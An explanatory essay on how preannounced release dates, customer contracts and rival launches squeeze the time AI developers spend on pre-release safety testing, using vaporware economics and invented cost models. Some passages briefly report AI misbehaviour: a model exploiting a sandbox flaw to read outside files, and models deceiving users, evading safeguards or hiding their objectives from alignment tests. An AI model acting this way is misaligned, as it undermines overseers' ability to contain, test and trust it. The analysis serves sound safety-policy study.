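# How product preannouncements and customer commitments affect the time AI developers spend on safety testing

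## What are preannouncements, customer commitments and evaluation windows?

A product preannouncement is a firm's public statement about a product's features or release date, made before anyone can buy or use it. Computer companies have made preannouncements for decades, and economists have studied how they affect buyers, rivals and the announcing firm since the 1980s. Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now make them too. They publish test results for models that outsiders can't use yet, and sometimes they name a release date.

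Before release, the same developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. Much of this testing happens when the model is nearly finished. If the model is behind schedule by then and the company has already told people when it will arrive, the company must either delay the release or fit the testing into fewer days.

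### Where deadlines come from

The Justice Department's *Memorandum Of The United States Of America*, filed in January 1995 in an antitrust case against Microsoft, defines preannouncement in much the same way as the definition above. The court had asked about "vaporware", and the department's lawyers found that dictionaries disagreed about its meaning. One defined it as announced software that may never appear, and another as software that misses its announced date by a long way. A third gave the example of Apple's System 7 operating system, which appeared two years later than the public had been led to expect. All the definitions involved a preannouncement. In the lawyers' view, a preannouncement breaks antitrust law only if the firm knows it is false and it adds to market power.

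In *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004), Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan define a preannouncement more narrowly, as a formal, deliberate communication well in advance of the product's introduction. An executive's remark in an interview might not qualify. The broader definition is more useful for AI, because a casual remark from the head of a large developer can set expectations about as well as a press release.

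Vaporware is a preannounced product that arrives very late or never, whether through honest error or deliberate deception. Honest errors are common and can result from technical problems, poor management or too few resources. Wu and colleagues cite a count of 123 key software products that firms announced ahead of launch between 1985 and 1995, of which 47% came out more than three months late. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models the deliberate kind, in which an established firm announces plans for a new product to discourage a rival from developing the same thing.

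When an announced date passes with no product, an outsider can't easily tell whether the firm never meant to ship or sincerely set an optimistic date. The difference matters a good deal for safety testing, because the sincere firm ends up short of time to test a real product, while a firm that never meant to ship has nothing to test.

A customer commitment is a promise to a particular buyer or partner, usually in a contract, to deliver a product or capability by a date. The public may never hear of it, but the customer has probably made plans around it and may be able to punish a delay. Wu and colleagues call this ability "partner power" and list bad word of mouth, reduced cooperation and an end to the relationship among the penalties. In their example, a late operating system can force the companies writing programs for it to stretch their budgets for 6 to 18 months or abandon projects.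 Partners have less power when they are small, or when they have already spent heavily on work that is useful only with that supplier's product. By that reasoning, a start-up that has built everything on one AI model is less able to enforce a date than a government department or a big cloud company.

A rival's expected launch can also put pressure on a firm's schedule, even if the firm has promised nothing and the rival's date is only a rumour. Rivals can also prompt a firm to make its own preannouncement. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, about a quarter of preannouncements were responses to a competitor's announcement or product.

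In practice these pressures overlap, but a firm escapes each in a different way. It can move a date it announced itself, but it loses some credibility. To move a contract date, it may need the customer's agreement or have to pay. It cannot control a rival's date, but its only reason to match that date is fear of losing business.

### From near-final model to release

Training an AI model produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments. Towards the end, the developer chooses a release candidate, the version it expects to ship. The evaluation window is the time from when testers receive a near-final model until the developer releases it.

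A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes how Anthropic evaluated several snapshots during training. Anthropic then based its final judgement of the risk on the release candidate and the trend across the earlier snapshots.

Some internal tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at virology or hacking. Others check whether the model deceives its users, ignores their restrictions or works around its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, every covered model first goes through "scalable evaluations", which are proxies for the real danger. The company then weighs other evidence, such as red-teaming (experts trying to get harmful results out of the model) and resource-intensive tests by outside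 organisations.

The work that involves people is harder to speed up. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts then graded the plans. Extra computing power does little to shorten the time it takes to recruit these people and wait for the grades.

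Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that get access to a model before release to test it. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also examined it. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a developer would still rather learn of such a problem before launch.

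If testing reveals a problem, the developer can train the model further, add filters that block certain requests, or limit who gets access. It then has to check that the fix works. OpenAI commits to withholding a model if its remaining risk is above acceptable levels, until further safeguards reduce that risk.

The release decision comes next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards. A board committee oversees the company's leaders, who can approve or reject the group's recommendations. So the people who make the final decision on whether testing is sufficient are also responsible for the launch date. The system card normally appears on release day, so outsiders learn what the testers found only once the model is out.

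### Why earlier results go stale

A test result applies to the version that the testers had. More training can add abilities or change how the model responds to a dangerous request, and fixing one problem can cause another. A result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI treats any single capability measurement as a lower bound, because better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) may later enable the same model to do more.

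Retesting a model after every small change would be impractical, so companies set conditions for when to retest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects these conditions. OpenAI's policy covers updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability and significant changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Google DeepMind does a further risk assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Amazon re-evaluates before major updates that could meaningfully enhance a model's capabilities. Someone has to decide what counts as "material" or "meaningful", and a team close to a launch has a reason to decide that a change doesn't qualify.

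Anthropic made this kind of compromise when it tested for biological and chemical risk. Participants in its human-run exercises generally used an earlier snapshot that lacked the usual safeguards but that the company considered representative of the finished model. The automated tests for the more severe of its two weapons thresholds ran on the final version. Using the earlier snapshot was technically sound because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. But the approach works only if later training had little effect on the capabilities being tested.

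### A schedule with numbers

Suppose a developer sets its release for day 60 and expects training to finish on day 30, leaving 30 days for testing. If training runs 20 days late and the release date holds, testers get the model on day 50 and have 10 days. The evaluation window has shrunk by two-thirds, although nobody decided to cut testing.

| Case | Model reaches testers | Release | Evaluation window |
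|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Day 30 | Day 60 | 30 days |
| Training 20 days late, date holds | Day 50 | Day 60 | 10 days |
| Training 20 days late, release moves by 20 days | Day 50 | Day 80 | 30 days |
| Training on time, release moves forward to match a rival | Day 30 | Day 45 | 15 days |

The last row shows how a rival's launch can do similar damage from the other end, even when training goes to plan.

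Shortening the evaluation window is more harmful than the number of lost days suggests, because developers also need time to fix problems and retest. Suppose the first round of tests takes eight days, fixing what it reveals takes five, and retesting takes five more. These 18 days fit within the original 30-day window. In a 10-day window, testers can finish the first round, but the developer then has only two days for repairs and retesting that take ten.

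A release can also have more than one evaluation window. If outside testers get access three days after the internal team, they have seven days to test. If the developer changes the model on day 55, testers have five days with the version that the public receives.

Calendar days are a rough measure of how much testing gets done. A developer with more staff and computing power can run automated tests side by side and do in 10 days what once took 20. Outside testers often get less done per day. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that they often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits, and that some now get days to test when they used to get weeks.

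### Claims with and without a date

A preannouncement is a dated promise or a capability claim made about a product that isn't out yet. "Our new model will be available on 1 March" is a dated promise. A benchmark score or an impressive demonstration is a capability claim, which doesn't need to include a date.

When a firm promises a product by a specific date, everyone can see whether it kept the promise, and each day that training overruns leaves one day less for the remaining work, including safety testing. A vaguer promise, such as "this summer", leaves some slack until the summer is nearly over.

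A capability claim sets no release date, so any pressure it puts on testing time is indirect. Customers may delay buying the current product while they wait for the better one, which costs the firm money every week. Rivals may bring their own launches forward. The claim can also discourage safety fixes, because if a fix lowers a score the firm has already advertised, the firm must either disappoint people or weaken the fix. These mechanisms are plausible, but a capability claim alone is weak evidence that any of them operated.

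A preannouncement can even accompany more testing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of internal tests on an upcoming model called Astra, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the more severe of the two levels in its safety policy. Although the statement reads as a warning, it was a preannouncement because it publicly described features of an unreleased product. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further evaluations had changed the finding from "might reach" the critical level to "meets" it, and the company concluded that the model required stronger safeguards. A firm committed to a mid-August launch would have had to base its release decision on the earlier, less certain finding.

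### Testing and risk before the window opens

The evaluation window ends at public release, but a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. Internal deployment matters because pre-release tests don't catch everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a new model after limited staff use revealed failures that its tests had missed. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, has argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by the British government's AI Security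 Institute, also describes risks emerging during development.

In the late schedule above, a developer that lets its staff use the model as soon as it arrives on day 50 has a 10-day evaluation window before public release and none before internal use.

Testing during training helps with both problems because it can catch a danger before staff start relying on the model, and it leaves less to do in the final days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

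The length of an evaluation window depends on which version of the model starts the clock. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a minimum wait before a company may use a new model internally for anything except safety testing, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The wait could be counted from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version in use. Suppose testers receive a representative snapshot on day 35 and the finished model on day 50, and the model is released on day 60. The developer could honestly report a window of 25 days, counted from the snapshot, or 10 days, counted from the finished model.

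## Why do firms announce products before they are ready, and how do rivals respond?

A firm that announces a product early can influence customers who might otherwise sign up with a competitor, and rivals who might otherwise spend the next year building the same thing. Economists have modelled several ways the firm could gain from this. When the target is a rival, the firm usually hopes the rival will give up, which would take pressure off everyone's schedule. If the rival stays in the market and hurries, the pressure would increase.

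### Getting buyers to wait

Some products, such as telephones, become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied markets with network effects in which a new technology doesn't work with the old one. This incompatibility hurts the first people to switch most, because hardly anyone else uses the new technology yet. Buyers may therefore stick with the old technology even when the new one is better. But they can also rush to the new technology, leaving owners of the old one with few other users.

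An announcement matters in this kind of market because each person who buys the old product makes it more attractive to the next buyer. Suppose 100 people a month enter the market and the new product is six months away. If nobody knows about it, the old product gains 600 users before the launch and the new one starts with none. If half of those people hear the news and wait, the old product gains 300 users and the new one has 300 customers ready to buy, a difference that could decide which one becomes the standard.

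The announcements in Farrell and Saloner's model are all true but can still do harm. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) points out that the people who wait may be well informed and better off for waiting, while existing users and some later buyers would have preferred the old technology to survive.

A firm can also lie about when a product will be ready. Another paper titled *Vaporware* (Levy, 1996) models a firm that knows whether its upgrade will arrive in period 3, 4 or 5, while buyers can only guess. Buyers who expect it in period 3, the next period, buy the firm's existing product for more than it costs to make, because they want to be in the larger network. A firm whose upgrade will arrive later therefore has a reason to promise period 3.

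Whether it does so depends on how trusting the buyers are. If they thought period 3 more likely than not, and gave period 4 more than a one-in-three chance, all three types of firm announce period 3. If they doubt period 3 but still find period 4 plausible, the middle firm tells the truth and only the slowest one lies. Levy describes a firm that lies successfully as cashing in on its reputation for honesty. The slowest firm needs to lie only once. After missing period 3, it admits that the upgrade will come in period 5, because the first lie has already won it enough customers. However, the model has infinitely many possible outcomes, and Levy chose one in which a firm can gain from lying.

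### Bluffing a rival out of the market

Firms can also aim announcements at a company deciding whether to enter the market. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, models an incumbent that alone knows whether it has a new version of its product. A potential entrant would do well against an incumbent with nothing new and badly against one with a better product, so the incumbent wants to appear to have one.

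A simpler example with invented numbers shows how much incumbents can bluff before a rival enters anyway. Suppose 30% of incumbents have the new product. A rival gains 4 by entering against an incumbent without it and loses 6 against an incumbent with it. If *p* is the probability that the incumbent has the product, the rival's expected gain from entering is 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*. At 30% the expected gain is 1, so the rival enters. At 40% it is zero, and the rival stays out at that probability or any higher one, assuming it doesn't enter when it expects to gain nothing.

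Now suppose 300 of 1,000 incumbents have the product, and all 300 announce it. Some of the other 700 bluff by announcing it too.

| Bluffers among the 700 | Total announcing | Share of announcements that are true | Rival's expected gain from entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100% | −6 |
| 350 (50%) | 650 | 46% | −0.6 |
| 450 (64%) | 750 | 40% | 0 |
| 700 (100%) | 1,000 | 30% | +1 |

Up to 450 of the 700 firms, about 64%, can bluff before the rival stops taking announcements seriously. At that point most announcements are false, but they still keep the rival from entering. If all 700 bluff, the rival learns nothing from an announcement and enters as it would have anyway.

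The result depends on how much the rival stands to lose. If the rival would lose 1 instead of 6 by entering against a real product, it stays out only when it is at least 80% sure that the product exists, and at most about 11% of incumbents without a product can bluff. If both firms can make money in the market, no announcement will keep the rival out.

In Haan's own equilibrium, unlike in this example, every incumbent without the new version bluffs. The incumbent signals through the quantity it sells before the new version is due. An incumbent with the new version sells to half of the potential buyers, and one without it sells the same amount. The rival therefore learns nothing, and stays out only if the odds were already bad enough to discourage it. Buyers are worse off than they would be if everyone knew whether the incumbent had the new version. But being able to bluff makes research more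 profitable for the incumbent, so it may fund projects it would otherwise have skipped. Haan therefore finds the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

### What keeps announcements honest

In the example, each incumbent without the product would rather bluff than stay silent, but the bluff fails if they all do it. Bluffing can therefore work only if something limits how many of them bluff.

In the model of Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), a firm that can develop a product cheaply is a dangerous competitor, so a rival that believes it is facing one has less reason to develop its own version. An ambitious announcement can therefore signal low development costs, and a firm with higher costs may imitate it if the penalty for missing the date is small enough. Bayus, Jain and Rao assume that false announcements carry a penalty. Choi and colleagues object that this assumption is unexplained, and they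 try to explain it.

In Choi and colleagues' 2010 model, a firm develops two products in turn, each of which proves good or mediocre. The firm always wants buyers to wait for its product and faces no direct penalty for lying, so if there were only one product, buyers would have no reason to believe its announcement. With a second product to come, buyers can punish a lie about the first by refusing to wait for the second. The firm loses most from this if the second product is likely to be good, so more innovative firms admit when their first product is mediocre, while less innovative firms claim that it is good. Announcements about the second product carry no information, because the firm has no later product for which it needs buyers' trust.

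Their formulas show how much a firm's announcements can affect its reputation. Suppose firms' chances of developing a good product are spread evenly between zero and one, and those with at least an even chance tell the truth. When a firm promises a good product, buyers raise their estimate that it is good from 50% to only 57%, because many weaker firms make the same promise. If the product turns out mediocre, buyers give the firm's next product a 22% chance of being good, compared with 67% if the firm had admitted that the first was mediocre.

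Franklin Fisher and two co-authors argued in a 1983 book on the antitrust case against IBM that deliberate lies would be rare because a liar would soon lose credibility. Choi and colleagues' model partly supports this argument. Lies are not rare in the model, but buyers discount them and are still better off with announcements than without. Choi and colleagues warn that buyers may not be better off where there are network effects, because one group's decision to wait can then harm everyone who bought the old product.

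### Reasons to stay silent

An announcement can also hurt the firm that makes it, because buyers who hear that a better version is coming may stop buying the current one. This is called the Osborne effect, after Osborne Computer. According to Wu and colleagues, the company announced its next computer too early, lost the income from its existing machines, and filed for bankruptcy.

The cost grows with the length of the wait. A firm that earns $10 million a month from its current product, and loses 30% of that because customers are waiting for the new one, gives up $3 million a month. If the wait lasts two months, the firm can probably absorb the loss and win most of those customers back at launch. An eight-month wait loses it $24 million, and a small company may run out of cash before the launch. Haan's model includes a similar cost. Buyers who are certain that no new version is coming will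 pay up to 50% more for the old one, so an incumbent that bluffs gives up some of that money to keep the rival away.

In a survey of technology companies, Wu and colleagues found that the more a new product threatened sales of an existing one, the longer it tended to slip past its announced date. They had expected firms to rush such products out. They suggest that managers become reluctant to replace something that sells well, and that the new product's profits look less attractive as the launch approaches. The Osborne effect is therefore a good reason not to announce early, but it is poor evidence that firms that do announce early will hurry to release the product.

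The effect is probably weaker for AI developers than it was for Osborne. Monthly subscribers normally get the next model without making another purchase, so they have little reason to wait for it. A company about to spend six months building a product around one model has more reason to wait.

A newcomer may stay silent for a different reason, to avoid warning the incumbent. Gerlach (2004), in *Announcement, Entry, and Preemption When Consumers Have Switching Costs*, considers an entrant whose potential customers might commit to the incumbent before the entrant arrives. An announcement persuades some of them to wait, but the incumbent can respond by cutting its prices and capturing the market first, so entrants don't always announce. Gerlach finds that this mix of announcements and silence is best for total welfare, although consumers might do better if announcements were banned. If nobody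 can verify the entrant's claims, some entrants announce vaporware, and even this can benefit consumers.

A firm can also stay silent to hide how well it expects a product to sell. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an incumbent and a potential entrant that each have a private estimate of demand for a new kind of product. If the incumbent is known for good forecasts, the rival will infer from an announcement that the market is worth entering. Such an incumbent therefore develops the product quietly and launches it by surprise ("suddenware") when early publicity would do little to increase demand, and announces truthfully when publicity would increase demand a lot. A poor forecaster's announcement reveals less about the market, and when publicity would add little demand, it prefers to bluff. Large AI developers can't hide their belief that better models will sell, since they are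 all already building them, but they may still want to hide how far along they are.

### What the evidence shows about buyers and schedules

Wu and colleagues sent a survey to marketing executives at 1,252 business units in computer hardware, software and telecommunications, and received usable answers about 113 preannouncements. About 70% of the products were late, by an average of 9.3 weeks and at most a year.

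In the survey, products were delayed longer when the firm had announced them to pre-empt or respond to a competitor. These firms may have been bluffing, or they may have panicked and announced products they had barely started to design, but the survey can't distinguish between the two. It also relies on executives' own accounts, and only 16% of those contacted replied.

Poor coordination between departments was even more clearly linked to delay than competition was. Wu and colleagues give the example of Monarch Computer, which promised its textile customers a new knitting machine within six months. According to its director of software development, the people selling the machine hadn't considered that its software might be hard to write in that time.

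The earlier count of 123 software products comes from Bayus, Jain and Rao, who also found that larger firms were less likely to have long delays. Wu and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern for firms that dominated their markets. Large firms have more reputation to lose, and regulators watch them more closely. The biggest AI developers are therefore not necessarily the most likely to miss dates, though a firm that reliably meets its dates might be sacrificing something else to do so.

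*The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War* (Dranove and Gandal, 2003) is the most detailed study of how an announcement affects sales. DVD players went on sale in the United States in early 1997. On 8 September, the electronics retailer Circuit City announced a competing format called DIVX, without a firm launch date. A DIVX disc would play for 48 hours after first use, and then the owner would have to pay again. DIVX machines could play DVDs, but DVD machines couldn't play DIVX discs. Four important studios had promised to release films in the new format, so people considering a DVD player had a reason to wait and see which format won.

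Sales had been rising and continued to rise for another four weeks, probably because shops had placed those orders before the announcement. They then fell through the rest of the year, although electronics sales usually rise towards Christmas. Sales in the last quarter of 1997 were 56% higher than in the quarter before, compared with an equivalent rise of 87% a year later.

Dranove and Gandal estimated from monthly data for April 1997 to June 2000 that the announcement cut sales of DVD players by about 20% while its effect lasted, after controlling for prices, the supply of films and the time of year. The result is only marginally significant, since its t-statistic is −1.51 and researchers usually look for something nearer −2. The true effect could be larger, because studios may have hesitated as well, or smaller, because growth had already been slow that summer and some other problem may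 have been holding DVDs back.

The effect was brief, whatever its size. In January 1998 Circuit City showed a DIVX prototype and admitted that a national launch was months away, and fears of a format war faded. Paramount and 20th Century Fox, which had both been holding out, committed to DVD later that year. DIVX went on sale nationally in September 1998 and was discontinued by the following June. Retailers had bought at most 165,000 DIVX players, compared with at least 1.9 million DVD players. Circuit City had invested more than $207 million in DIVX. Dranove and Gandal couldn't tell whether the company had announced early to slow the adoption of DVD or had believed that DIVX was nearly ready.

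### When the rival is already committed

The DVD manufacturers stayed in the market, and by the end of 1997 they were selling a second generation of players. They had already built factories and signed up studios, so it seems unlikely that an announcement could have persuaded them to leave. The study measured sales, so it can't show whether DIVX made them work faster.

When Airbus announced plans for a 555-seat airliner, Boeing responded by announcing a stretched version of its 747. According to Wu and colleagues, Boeing then dropped that plan in favor of a smaller, faster aircraft, which it later put on hold. The Airbus airliner entered service in 2007 as the A380.

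Most of the models leave out this kind of rival. Haan's rival can only enter or stay out, and the rivals in Bayus, Jain and Rao's model only decide whether to develop a product. In Levy's model, the competitor never gets an upgrade. Choi and colleagues' firm has no strategic rival, only suppliers selling an existing product at a competitive price. Gerlach's incumbent is already in the market, but it responds by cutting prices. The closest match is the model in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, where the entrant chooses how much to spend on research and development. In one extension, it can also start work immediately or wait to find out what the incumbent is really doing. However, this entrant hasn't yet committed to the market.

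A small change to the bluffing example shows why commitment matters. Suppose a rival is already building its product and is deciding whether to hurry. Launching first is worth 10 to it and launching second is worth 6. Hurrying guarantees that it launches first but reduces its payoff by 2, to 8. Keeping to its normal schedule yields 10 − 4*p*, where *p* is now the probability that the other firm launches first. If the rival puts that probability at 30%, the normal schedule yields 8.8 and the rival keeps to it. If an announcement raises its estimate to 60%, the normal schedule yields only 7.6 and the rival speeds up. A believable announcement would have kept a newcomer out of the market, but it makes this firm go faster, even if the announcement is a bluff and only this firm has a product to test.

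The large AI developers look more like this second rival. They have already spent heavily on computing power and staff, and a competitor's announcement won't lead them to stop making AI models. It might still deter a start-up or lead a large developer to drop a minor product. There are also few leading developers, so each has good reason to watch the others closely, as the firms in these economic models do.

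Other assumptions fit the AI market less well. Choi and colleagues assume that a customer who buys today can't switch when the new product arrives. That may be roughly true of a bank that has built its systems around one model, but a subscriber can use a competitor's model this month and come back the next. An early announcement does little to keep such a subscriber, and losing one for a few weeks does the developer little harm. Frequent releases should also make developers more honest, because buyers soon find out whether a claim was true, and the developer will want to sell them the next product. Finishing second matters less too, since the next chance to lead may be only months away.

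None of these models include investors, although an AI developer that needs to raise money may care more about them than about buyers or rivals. It isn't clear that early announcements impress investors. Wu and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which share prices rose after detailed announcements of new products but not after preannouncements. Circuit City's shares fell 24% between the DIVX announcement and the middle of January, though the company had other troubles at the time. Investors might respond differently to a private AI company raising money from a few large funds, but we can't tell from these studies.

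None of the models includes safety testing, and in most of them a firm can't release a product sooner by checking it less. In Levy's model, the firm can't change its release date, so if it lies about the date, the product arrives later than promised and buyers are disappointed, but nobody has rushed. In Choi and colleagues' model, the firm knows how good its product is before it announces anything. Read literally, these models predict that firms will break promises, but not that they will shorten evaluations.

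The link to testing is therefore an inference, which also assumes that a developer can launch earlier by testing less and that it doesn't bear the full cost of doing so. The first is clearly possible for an AI model. The second matters a lot in the example above. If half the cost of hurrying falls on the public, the rival counts it as 1 instead of 2, and hurrying yields 9. That is more than the 8.8 it would earn on its normal schedule at the original 30% estimate, so it would hurry even without an announcement.

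## When does a promised date lead a firm to cut testing?

A firm that has promised a release date can always miss it and keep testing. Whether it does depends on how much missing the date would hurt it and how much the extra testing is worth to it. Economists' models of preannouncements don't include testing, but a simple illustrative model can. All its numbers are invented.

### A model of testing time

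Suppose a firm expects to lose *A* if it releases a product with no testing. This is an expected loss, so a 1% chance of losing $10 billion counts as $100 million. It covers only what the firm itself would pay, such as compensation and lost customers. Each day of testing, including repairs, removes a fraction *λ* of whatever expected loss remains, and each day of delay costs the firm *c*. After *t* days the total cost is:

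*A*·exp(−*λt*) + *c*·*t*

One more day of testing saves *λA*·exp(−*λt*) and costs *c*. The saving shrinks as testing goes on, so the firm should stop when the two are equal:

*t*\* = (1/*λ*)·ln(*λA*/*c*)

With *A* = $100 million, *λ* = 0.05 and *c* = $1 million, *t*\* is 20·ln 5, or about 32 days. The total cost is then about $52 million, with $32 million from delay and $20 million from remaining risk that would cost the firm more to reduce than it would save.

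Software engineers have long used models like this. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes one by Goel and Okumoto that weighs the cost of each day of testing against the extra cost of fixing faults after release instead of before. If delay is expensive enough, the best policy in their model is not to test at all. In the example here, that happens once a day's delay costs $5 million.

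Suppose the firm has promised a date that leaves only 14 days for testing. Releasing on day 14 brings the total cost to about $63.7 million, which is $11.5 million more than releasing on day 32. If the missed-date cost is below $11.5 million, the firm breaks its promise and tests for the full 32 days. If it is above $11.5 million, the firm releases on day 14. The firm never releases on a day in between, such as day 20, because the missed-date cost is the same however late the release is.

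If the penalty instead grows with each late day, the firm releases on about day 24 at $0.5 million a day and keeps to day 14 at $1.5 million a day or more.

So far the model does not include harm to anyone outside the firm. If other people bear a further $100 million of expected loss, the best testing time overall is about 46 days. If the firm had to pay for that loss too, it would stop testing on day 14 only if missing the date cost it at least about $47 million.

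| Days of testing the promise leaves | Missed-date cost that makes the firm keep the date | The same, if the firm pays for all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $25.3 million | $81.9 million |
| 14 | $11.5 million | $47.3 million |
| 21 | $3.8 million | $24.9 million |
| 28 | $0.5 million | $11.3 million |

The last few days of testing before *t*\* are worth little to the firm, so even a small penalty for missing a promised date will make it give them up. The penalty must be much larger to make the firm cut testing to a week.

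### How far to trust the numbers

No developer knows its *A*. The logarithm limits the effect of a wrong estimate, so doubling *A* adds only 14 days to the best testing time. But the uncertainty makes the estimate easy to abuse. Somebody who wants to release on day 14 only has to argue that the expected loss is $40 million instead of $100 million, and 14 days becomes the best choice even without a deadline.

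The firm's own *A* also leaves out part of the losses from the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The cost of delay is just as uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If delaying a model cost even 3% of that, *c* would be over $5 million a day, and a firm with only $100 million at stake wouldn't test at all. Large developers do test, so presumably they think they have much more than that to lose, or a delay costs them less.

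The model also fixes *A* before testing starts, but much of the purpose of testing is to find out how dangerous the product is. Suppose testers discover on day 10 that the firm's expected loss was $200 million all along. The best release date then moves from day 32 to day 46, and a $20 million cost for missing the promised date is no longer enough to hold the firm to day 14. A firm that decided on its first day to keep the promise should therefore reconsider, though this may be hard once it has booked the launch event.

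Testing doesn't reduce risk at a steady rate either. Say automated tests finish on day 8 and remove $40 million of the $100 million, and a study with outside experts finishes on day 25 and removes another $40 million. Risk doesn't fall at all from day 9 to day 24. A firm that releases on day 14 gets no benefit from the expert study, while one that has promised day 24 could save $40 million by delaying one day. Researchers haven't agreed on a curve to use instead of a steady rate. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) notes that they have proposed hundreds of models of software reliability, based on different assumptions, which has made it harder for developers to choose one.

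Tests may also become less informative. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline, because the models have become better at hiding their objectives. If a firm's tests become somewhat weaker, its best choice is to run them for longer. For example, if *λ* falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the best testing time rises from 32 days to about 37. But if *λ* falls to 0.01, a day of testing never saves more than it costs, and the firm's best choice is to skip testing. A rule that relied on the firm's self-interest would therefore fail when the tests were weakest.

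Running tests in parallel lets the firm do more testing before a deadline. If doubling the number of testers doubled *λ* to 0.1, a 14-day window would leave an expected loss of $25 million instead of $50 million. The model doesn't include the cost of the extra testers, and some work won't go faster with more people.

### What a rule can change

A rule could target the promise, the cost of missing the date, the firm's share of the harm, or the amount of testing the law requires. The table compares these options for a firm whose promised date leaves 14 days for testing, when missing that date would cost $20 million and when it would cost $50 million.

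| Change | Release if a missed date costs $20 million | Release if it costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Firm promises day 28 instead | Day 28 | Day 28 |
| Missed-date cost halves | Day 32 | Day 14 |
| Firm pays for all the harm | Day 46 | Day 14 |
| Law requires 20 days of testing | Day 32 | Day 32 |

Making the firm pay for all the harm gives the best result in the middle column but no improvement in the last one, where the missed-date cost is above the $47 million threshold. Liability encourages testing while deadlines discourage it, so a liability rule that works for a firm with no promises to keep may do nothing for one with a large contract.

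In the last row, the firm tests for 32 days even though the law requires only 20. The law has made it impossible to keep the promise, so the penalty no longer affects how long the firm tests. This would probably happen only once. Next time the firm would know about the law and promise day 20, and it would miss that date to test for 12 more days only if the penalty was below about $4.6 million. A minimum number of days also doesn't ensure that any testing happens, since a firm could comply by holding the product back without testing it.

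A firm that bears only a small share of the harm can end up testing no more than a firm that bears none. In the example, a firm does no testing if it bears $20 million or less of the expected loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that as liability approaches zero for companies that deploy AI agents, their spending on checking the agents' work falls to the minimum feasible level.

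But more liability can also reduce investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. In that setting, adding liability raises safety investment directly but lowers it indirectly, and either effect can be larger. Moving existing liability from the businesses to the supplier changes only the supplier's fees, which rise to cover it.

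*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes requiring a developer to set money aside before it deploys a very capable system. The developer forfeits the money if it deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on the company being able to pay after a disaster, and nobody has to estimate *A* correctly. If certification took more than 14 days and the deposit was $40 million, missing the promised date would have to cost the firm $51.5 million, instead of $11.5 million, to make it deploy on day 14.

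### What a delay costs

The best-known estimate of what firms lose by missing a promised date is based on share prices. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 firms that publicly announced they would miss a promised introduction date. The firms' market value fell by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars, around the announcement, after allowing for how the shares would normally have moved. The loss varied with the firm's size, how diversified it was and how competitive its industry was.

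Besides the cost of missing the date, this figure includes the sales that investors expected the firm to lose while customers waited, which belong in *c*, and the effect of anything investors learned from the delay about the firm's management or the state of the product. Some of that bad news would have come out anyway if the firm had shipped a poor product on time.

The sample also has a selection problem, because it includes only firms that chose to be late or had no choice. Firms that expected a larger penalty had more reason to ship on time, and those that did wouldn't be in the sample. If there were many of them, the average penalty facing firms with a promised date could be higher than 5.25%.

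Delay is probably more expensive where products don't stay current for long. Georgia Tech, describing later work by Hendricks and Singhal, points to the short life cycles of software and hardware. Drugs stay current longer, but a late drug loses part of its patent protection, and doctors may already be prescribing something else. An AI model that will be replaced by a better one six months after its planned release loses a sixth of its useful life if it ships a month late.

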